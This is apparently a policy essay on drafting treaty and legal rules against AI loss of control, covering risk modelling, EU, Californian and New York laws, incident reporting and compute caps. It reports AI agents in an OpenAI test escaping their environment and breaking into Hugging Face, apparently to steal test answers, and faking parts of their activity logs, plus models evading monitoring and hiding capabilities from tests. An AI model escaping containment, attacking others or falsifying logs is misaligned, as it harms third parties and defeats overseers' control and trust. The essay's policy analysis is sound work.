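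Developers can learn more from limited tests by building a risk model, a calculation that combines the steps leading from an AI system's abilities to actual harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that risk models help identify the easiest step to block in a chain of events and compare precautions. Two models may give different estimates of the harm and still show that the same precaution reduces it most.

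The same models are poorly suited to showing that a system is below a threshold. They cover only the scenarios somebody thought of, so many probably give a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator deciding whether to license a system needs an upper bound. Most of the models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because a system good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Modelling the links is laborious because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. In the nuclear example, overlooking one such link made the calculated risk a hundred times too low.

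Nobody can check the results against experience either, because the catastrophes haven't happened and records of near misses are poor. Some researchers fill the gaps by using language models to simulate experts, and so rely on AI to estimate the danger from AI. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons. They consider the risk of loss of control even harder to estimate, because it has no historical precedents and no standard catalogue of the steps that would lead to it.

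The simulated test cases offer some grounds for optimism. The researchers scored 13 models on how far their aims diverged from people's, how much harm they could do, and how well they evaded monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they expected loss of control to require all three traits. Across the models, the combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often a model completed a harmful task undetected. The correlation was weaker, at 0.57, for individual models in individual scenarios.

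A regulator could use such a score to decide which models to examine first, but not to calculate a probability per year, because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in the world. For now, a regulator that insisted on 1 in 10,000 would have to reject nearly every frontier model or accept an estimate based largely on judgement.

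### Duties already in law

Lawmakers have adopted parts of this approach, but without a common numerical threshold. The European Union's rules come closest to the redrafted clause. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how they can comply. The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A signatory must define in advance how much risk it will accept, hold back any model that exceeds that level, and explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before release.

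Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The Code is weak on evidence. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found that it does not define the term and that experts do not agree on what qualifies.

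California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers the risk that a model will evade the control of its developer or user and contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are not a risk threshold in the sense used here, because they set a minimum severity for the disaster without limiting its probability. The law lets each developer choose its own risk threshold.

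| | Redrafted clause | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it could contribute to a disaster of the stated size |
| Who sets the threshold | The treaty | The developer | The developer |
| Who judges the evidence | An independent body | The developer, usually with outside evaluators, and the AI Office can challenge it | The developer |
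| If the evidence falls short | The state must stop the system | The developer must not go ahead | The developer must do what its own framework says |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but developers do not have to comply until 1 January 2027. It too requires them to publish safety frameworks. The bill the legislature first passed would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, which closely follows California's law, dropped this ban. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and all three states also require developers to report incidents.

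In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) observes that Californian law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A newer law creates government-approved auditors, but developers don't have to use them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, and emergency off switches. On 18 November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Moses expects the federal government to resist any binding standard, because a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

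These laws change what companies must do, though by less than the redrafted clause would. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but not for writing an undemanding one, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

### Safety on paper

A state could satisfy the redrafted clause on paper by appointing a judge who always approves. Something close to this has happened in both industries that Russell cites as models.

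*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when people followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". In 2008 the plant's operator calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, nearly three times the height the plant was built to withstand. The operator was still studying the matter when a wave of about that size flooded the backup generators.

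The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing had rated a malfunction of the software involved in the crashes as less than catastrophic, and so had let the software rely on a single sensor.

California accuses OpenAI of a similar gap between what it said and what it did. In November 2026, the state's Attorney General sued the company under unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the attack on Hugging Face in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs over several weeks that its agents had left the testing environment. It adds that, by OpenAI's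 own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

The agents in that case escaped during a test. A rule requiring proof only before release, as Russell proposed in 2023, would not yet have applied to them, so the redrafted clause also covers training and testing.

An independent judge is the main protection against empty compliance. The experts at the workshop agreed that no organisation should both work for a developer and audit it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a more intrusive proposal for laws that place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators voluntarily. Embedded evaluators would be harder to mislead than someone who reads a published framework, though they might come to depend on the company's goodwill.

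A rival government has more trouble verifying compliance, but it can refuse a product that crosses its border. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. It could do so because no country has to let an aircraft fly merely because another has certified it. Governments can likewise test any foreign model they can buy or download, and keep it off their markets if it fails. The EU relies on its control over market access when it regulates American companies.

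That power does not extend to a model a developer uses only internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, or to a system an army never sells. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and SB 53 regulates developers, not the Pentagon. A government would also be tempted to cheat on the redrafted clause, because secretly skipping the tests could put it months ahead of a rival. To prove that it had run them properly, it would have to show the rival how its most advanced systems work and where they fail, which is what a military rival would most like to know. Without technical verification, each government would have to trust the other's certificates.

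## Requiring states to report incidents and near misses

A government can choose whether to tell anyone about an AI accident even though, as the objector says, it does not choose to have one. Governments have often kept accidents secret.

On Saturday 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. No Soviet leader intended the explosion, but the government chose to delay telling other countries about it. On Monday morning, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences that evening. For nearly three days, families in neighbouring countries did not know they had reason to keep children indoors or cows off fresh grass.

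### The parts of a reporting duty

Drafters have to decide which events trigger a report, when it is due, who receives it, what it contains, how to protect whoever makes it, and what the recipients do next.

The most important part of a reporting requirement is which events trigger it. If only serious harm counts, governments will mostly receive reports of disasters they have already heard about. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, can give a warning in time. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

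A trigger can also be too broad. If agents under test act without permission as often as the UK's AI Security Institute found, an office that received an urgent notice of every such action worldwide might overlook the important ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest requiring brief reports for a wide range of incidents and more demanding reports for a narrower range. They would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's view of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. Loss of control would be enough to require a report, but developers would not have to establish that it had occurred before reporting an incident. Most incidents could wait for a periodic summary.

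A reporting deadline depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when a developer discovers an incident, the developer can investigate slowly without missing the deadline. The clock can also start earlier, when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident. A very short deadline may distract engineers who are still trying to stop the system, so Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice first and a full report afterwards.

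The body that receives reports has to be able to act on them. Developers in California report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An emergency office is a sensible place to report an imminent disaster, but it may struggle to judge why a model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a report that stays in a state agency with little authority imposes the burden of reporting without most of the benefits.

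California asks only for the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list what a government would still need to know, including how hard the testing environment was to escape and whether the developer had switched off the model's usual safeguards. It would also need to know how long the developer took to notice and to regain control, and whether anything similar had happened before. Without such details, a regulator can't tell whether the incident reflects something remarkable about the model or a carelessly built test.

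Protection from punishment makes people more willing to report. After the TWA crash, American regulators arranged for pilots to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Recipients can use a report to protect people immediately or to prevent the next incident. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a spreading system, by cutting off the data centres, networks or power it depends on, from removing the threat permanently. Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential when a system crosses borders, and governments can coordinate a response only if they know about the incident.

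As a reporting duty, the nine-word clause might become:

> Whoever runs an AI system shall tell their government within 24 hours of having reason to believe that the system has gone beyond the limits they set, or that they cannot promptly stop it, whether or not it has done harm. Within another 24 hours, that government shall notify an international secretariat and every state the system may affect. It shall say what happened, what the system can reach and whether the system is still running, and shall send a full account within 60 days. No Party shall punish anyone for reporting or use the report as evidence against them. If the secretariat hears of an incident from another source, it shall ask the governments concerned, and they shall reply within 24 hours.

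To avoid a flood of urgent notices, drafters could let incidents that affect nobody outside the developer go into a quarterly summary.

### The nuclear convention of 1986

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union signed it on the first day. The Convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country where the accident happened must then notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

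The required content is much more detailed than California's and includes the time and place of the accident, its known or assumed cause, how it is likely to develop, the weather that will carry the radiation, and the protective measures taken or planned. For an escaped AI system, the equivalent of the weather forecast would be a list of the computers and accounts it could reach.

The Convention sets no penalties and no deadline in hours, and the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether it is significant for other countries. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to.

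The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a mixed record. Japan informed the IAEA on the day the tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011. But when the plant's operator began releasing some 11,500 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea a few weeks later, South Korea complained that it had received no warning. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought the Mayak reprocessing plant was the most likely source. Russia denied this, and no country has reported the release. Since the levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone, the Convention arguably did not require a report.

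In a more troubling case, an explosion during a Russian missile test at Nyonoksa in August 2019 killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Over the next few days, several Russian stations in the network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data.

In each of these cases, foreign instruments made it harder to stay silent, because radiation drifts across borders and its composition gives clues to its source. An escaped AI system may also leave traces abroad, but they may not reveal who built it. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore depend more on the honesty of governments, or on people inside the company that built the system.

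### The health regulations of 2005

Before 2005, the international rules on disease reporting covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government had no duty to report it, and told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak only in February 2003, after the WHO had asked.

The International Health Regulations, which states revised in 2005, cover new diseases by setting four criteria for assessing an event: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If a government finds that an event meets at least two of these, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, including SARS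 and smallpox, are always notifiable.

This design would suit AI because states could report an incident without first settling what loss of control means. If AI agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, an official asking similar questions would probably answer yes to at least two, since the event was unexpected and could have spread across borders.

The Regulations also let the WHO act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It can ask a government to confirm an event, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. The sample clause gives its secretariat the same power, because otherwise it would depend entirely on reports from the states with the most reason to stay silent.

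When Covid-19 appeared, the 24-hour rule did not produce prompt disclosure, although the WHO's power to ask questions did produce an answer within days. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The WHO asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, a day late. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but scientists did not publish the sequence until 11 January.

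In November 2021, South Africa quickly reported a new variant of the virus, later called Omicron, as the Regulations require. Within days, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that the bans punished it for its skill at sequencing. The Regulations require states to justify restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice, but this requirement did little to help South Africa. A government deciding whether to report an AI incident would remember such cases. If other countries responded to a report by banning the developer's products, the next developer to have an incident might not disclose it.

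### When loss of control over AI is reportable

No treaty yet requires states to report AI incidents to each other. Existing laws require companies to report incidents to governments, and a state would need such reports before it could notify anyone else.

California's SB 53 has four triggers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, under which a "critical safety incident" means any of the following:

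- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

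A developer must therefore report a loss of control if it injures somebody. If nobody is hurt, the developer has to report it only if the damage exceeds $1 billion or the deception trigger applies. The developer would probably not have to report a model that escaped its control without deceiving anyone and did $900 million of damage but injured nobody. The law does not define loss of control, so a developer can also dispute whether it occurred.

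New York's RAISE Act has the same triggers but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have covered some incidents without injury, such as the escape of a model's weights or a critical failure of its controls, if they showed an increased risk of serious harm.

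The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health or property. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

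| Rule | When loss of control is reportable | Deadline | Was the July 2026 attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If it injures or kills someone, does over $1 billion of damage, or involves deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, according to a state official |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
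| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | If it has one of the listed serious consequences | "Without undue delay", with 2 to 15 days under the Code | Unclear |
| Sample clause | If a system gets outside its limits or its operators cannot promptly stop it | 24 hours to the government, then 24 hours to other states | Yes |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents escaped the testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack another company. Mission Local describes this as an effort to steal the answers to the test.

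The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected it that week and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

It had also told the police, and knew an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI did not know either. The software developer Simon Willison pieced together the sequence from a talk by OpenAI staff (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In his timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July without realising that its own agents had carried it out. It found out on the 20th, when it contacted Hugging Face again about an internal investigation, and it told the public the next day. Hugging Face had known of the attack for about a week when OpenAI learned that its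 own agents were responsible.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was small, so only the deception trigger could have applied. Arnold and Llerena had examined that trigger in July and found each element arguable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not designed the test to provoke deception. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially greater risk of catastrophe, because the attack was far from causing mass injury.

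Some of the missing evidence appeared in late August, when the evaluator METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The finding makes deception easier to establish, though the link to catastrophe is still open to dispute. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the trigger, that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether it has to report, even though reports are meant to start investigations.

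The answer is unclear under EU law. The Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters wanted to hear about attacks like this one. But the Act's definition does not mention them, and the Act exempts the testing of models that are not yet on the market. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, uncertainty about the definition may partly explain why OpenAI did not report another incident, in May. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

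A faster deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI went public on the 21st. Counting from 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's fifteen-day deadline on 4 August. An earlier trigger might have made more difference. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity showed that agents were getting outside their limits, the sample clause would have required a report about two months before the attack. Even a quarterly summary at the end of June would have arrived nine days before the attack, though it might not have led anyone to act.

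What the public learned later also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company gave METR and Redwood Research, another research group, temporary access to investigate, and both agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. A government with a legal right to a full account would not have to accept such terms.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by 24 August it was asking California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In its November recommendations, the governor's office proposed expanding incident reporting. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety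 Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but for now the threshold that the attack did not meet remains law.

### Reasons to hide an incident

A developer or government that has had an accident will compare the cost of reporting it with the cost of being caught hiding it. Suppose a report would cost a developer r in lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment. If it stays silent, others find out with probability q, and it then pays an extra penalty D on top of r. Silence costs q(r + D) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if

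> D > r(1 − q)/q

Suppose r is $20 million. If a victim is likely to trace the attack, so that q is 80 percent, a penalty of just over $5 million is enough. If the incident stayed inside the developer's own computers and q is 5 percent, the penalty must exceed $380 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million falls short of both figures, and New York's rises only to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Fines of that size would be enough only when discovery was nearly certain or reporting cost very little.

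The known cases are consistent with this, though there are too few to prove it. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack after the victim had published an account and called in the police. According to Mission Local, agents had already hijacked a German website in May, and that incident became public only when Reuters reported it. OpenAI may not have recognised the incident at the time, so it did not necessarily choose to stay silent.

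Employees can make discovery more likely. If protected whistleblowers raised q from 5 to 40 percent in the example, the necessary penalty would fall from $380 million to $30 million. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who finds an escape while fixing a server might not be covered. New York's law has no whistleblower protection.

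Governments can also make reporting less risky for companies. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions that legislators see may omit companies' trade secrets. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it also keeps the details from outside researchers, who contributed much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

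Liability is harder to deal with. A developer that expects its report to become evidence in court will write as little as possible, but if reporting cancelled liability, developers would have less reason to be careful. The sample clause protects only the report, so a victim could still sue over the developer's conduct using other evidence. This protection would not have spared OpenAI from California's lawsuit, because the attack was already public.

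A state's strongest reason to hide an incident may be that reporting it would help a rival. The Soviet government's admission that a power reactor had exploded revealed little about its missiles. But a report that an unreleased model had escaped a well-defended testing environment would reveal roughly how capable the model was, and might expose weaknesses in the developer's security. A rival might then try to steal the model or speed up its own programme. States may therefore be least willing to report the most revealing incidents, which are also the ones other states most need to hear about.

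A state could leave out of its first notice how the system escaped and still report what it can reach and how to recognise it, which is what other countries need to protect themselves. It could give the technical account later to a small group of inspectors. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, since even knowing that a system escaped is informative. In the race model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, so sharing the information a state least wants to reveal could help both sides slow down. A government that thought it was ahead might disagree.

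Military systems would be the hardest to include. The 1986 Convention made reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, although the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1971 to tell each other about some of them. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes a US proposal to notify China of AI incidents that threaten national security. A treaty that exempted military systems would be easier to sign, but a developer could then avoid reporting by moving its most dangerous experiments into a military programme.

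## Limiting the development that could lead to loss of control

A treaty could prohibit the steps that lead to accidental loss of control over AI, rather than the accident itself. People take these steps deliberately, for example when they buy ten thousand chips, start a training run or let a model design its successor. Hernandez wanted lawmakers to ban precursors like these instead of the final harm.

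### What nuclear treaties count

Most nuclear agreements limit what governments make, own or set off. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. IAEA inspectors account for plutonium and enriched uranium by weight.

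When an agreement limits something inspectors can measure, nobody has to prove what a government intends. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. Its 2015 agreement with six powers capped its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, and in July 2019, about a year after the United States left the agreement, inspectors confirmed that Iran had passed the cap. They could confirm this even though Iran had no bomb, and they did not have to establish what it meant to do with the uranium.

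Measurement can still cause disputes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration later charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded this limit, partly because American analysts had calibrated their formula for estimating yields on tests in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the shock than the rock at the Soviet test site.

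Computing power is a promising thing to count when limiting AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research that describes it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. But AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power, whereas a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium however skilled its designers are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched with 10²² in just over four years.

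As a development limit, the nine-word clause might become:

> No Party shall carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. Each Party shall declare to an international inspectorate every run of more than 10²² operations and every site with more than 16 advanced AI chips. Each Party shall admit inspectors to any suspected site within 24 hours. The Parties shall review these figures every six months.

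The clause now caps the scale of training runs and no longer mentions control. A state would breach it as soon as a training run exceeded the cap, even if the model turned out to be harmless, but would still comply if a model trained below the cap escaped and did great damage. A state that exceeded the cap could hardly claim it was an accident, because nobody trains a model on that scale unintentionally.

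### Capping computing and banning research

The numbers in this clause come from a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI leaders, adds a cap of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. Without this cap, a developer could keep improving an old model instead of starting a new one.

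Other proposals draw the line elsewhere, as Scholefield and colleagues found in their review:

| Operations in training | What the figure marks |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Lowest threshold among the rival treaty proposals |
| 10²² | Monitoring starts under MIRI's draft |
| 10²⁴ | The ban starts under MIRI's draft |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 |
| 10²⁵ | Highest starting threshold among the proposals, and the EU AI Act's line for "systemic risk" |
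| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 starts to apply |

The proposed caps differ by a factor of 10,000, which suggests how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because of this uncertainty. It would have prevented the development of DeepSeek-R1, which people have used since 2025 without a catastrophe, though their proposal would let people keep using existing models.

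A cap can also miss dangerous models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ would not apply to those models.

MIRI's answer to improving efficiency is to restrict research as well. Under the companion text, a new international agency would control or ban work on:

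- methods that make frontier models more capable or more efficient
- training spread across scattered sites or ordinary consumer hardware
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and better ways of making them

This matters to the design because the draft lets somebody own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed on average, they would take four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, but only 15 days to complete one of 10²². If efficiency kept tripling each year, then in just over four years the owner could produce in those 15 days a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations.

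A research ban is much harder to apply accurately than a cap on computing. It would stop people from making harmless models cheaper to run, and it could miss an idea that a few researchers worked out in private. A single idea can greatly reduce the computing a model requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think a cap on computing would fail without such restrictions.

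The companion text also has a clever way to avoid having to prove intent. It forbids states from developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On its own, that ban would be open to most of the complaints about the nine-word clause. But the text adds that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming for superintelligence, so a government could not excuse itself by insisting that it had only wanted a better chatbot.

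### Tests that trigger a halt

Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of any model above a computing threshold, covering the model's behaviour and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. A large but harmless model could therefore go ahead, which MIRI's cap would not allow without a special exemption.

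The auditors would have to rely on immature tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes to a prompt can alter the results a good deal. Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a poor result is more informative than a good one. A model that cannot answer exam questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may not be able to help either. Righetti recommends experiments that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial in which only some novices get help from the model.

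Even a good test would halt more safe models than dangerous ones if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose auditors examine 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and their test flags eight of those 10 but also 10% of the safe models. They halt 27 models, 19 of them safe, and miss two dangerous ones. If they make the test stricter, and it flags nine of the 10 but also 30% of the safe models, they halt 66 models, 57 of them safe, and still miss one dangerous one. Auditors might reasonably accept this if the danger were extinction and a halt lasted a month, but developers would probably resent the 57 mistaken halts.

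Nor would a stricter test catch a model that recognised it and hid what it could do.

### Bans on self-improvement and self-copying

The Beijing scientists proposed forbidding systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval and help. Such a ban targets an activity that especially worries many researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

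Participants were divided over whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters expected them to be hard to apply. A forecaster explained the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a score on a coding test is easy to check but may have little to do with runaway improvement. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but there is no agreed way to measure it. One participant pointed out that even compiler optimisation, in which software makes other software run faster, might count.

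They also worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless. A researcher at a frontier company expected today's thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former employee of such a company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which also fairly sums up the case for a computing cap.

Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far AI has automated research. The sample was small and not random, as the interviewers invited 182 people and 25 agreed. The interviews also came before the rapid progress of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds. But 17 of them expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use, which is a good reason not to limit only systems that are publicly released.

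Developers have since begun to suggest what inspectors could measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee a company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Faisal also describes a proposal by Amodei that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. A waiting period has a start and an end, so an auditor with access to the company's logs could check it. The wait would also delay harmless uses, such as fixing a bug in training code, and companies could still use older models for dangerous research.

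A requirement for human approval is easier to evade. An employee who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them meets the wording of the Beijing clause, even though AI is doing the work.

A ban on self-copying is harder to test than it looks. Almost any agent that can run commands can copy files, so whether it can copy itself depends largely on whether it can reach its own weights and find another computer to run them on. Testers who provide the weights and a second computer might fail an ordinary coding assistant, but if they provide neither, they might pass a model that could escape as soon as it obtained a password.

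### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a proposal by Jakub Pachocki to use a different yardstick, called perplexity. A language model divides text into pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

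> loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)
>
> perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar developers from going below a certain perplexity until they had met some condition.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, say they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model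 IQ" and thought the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

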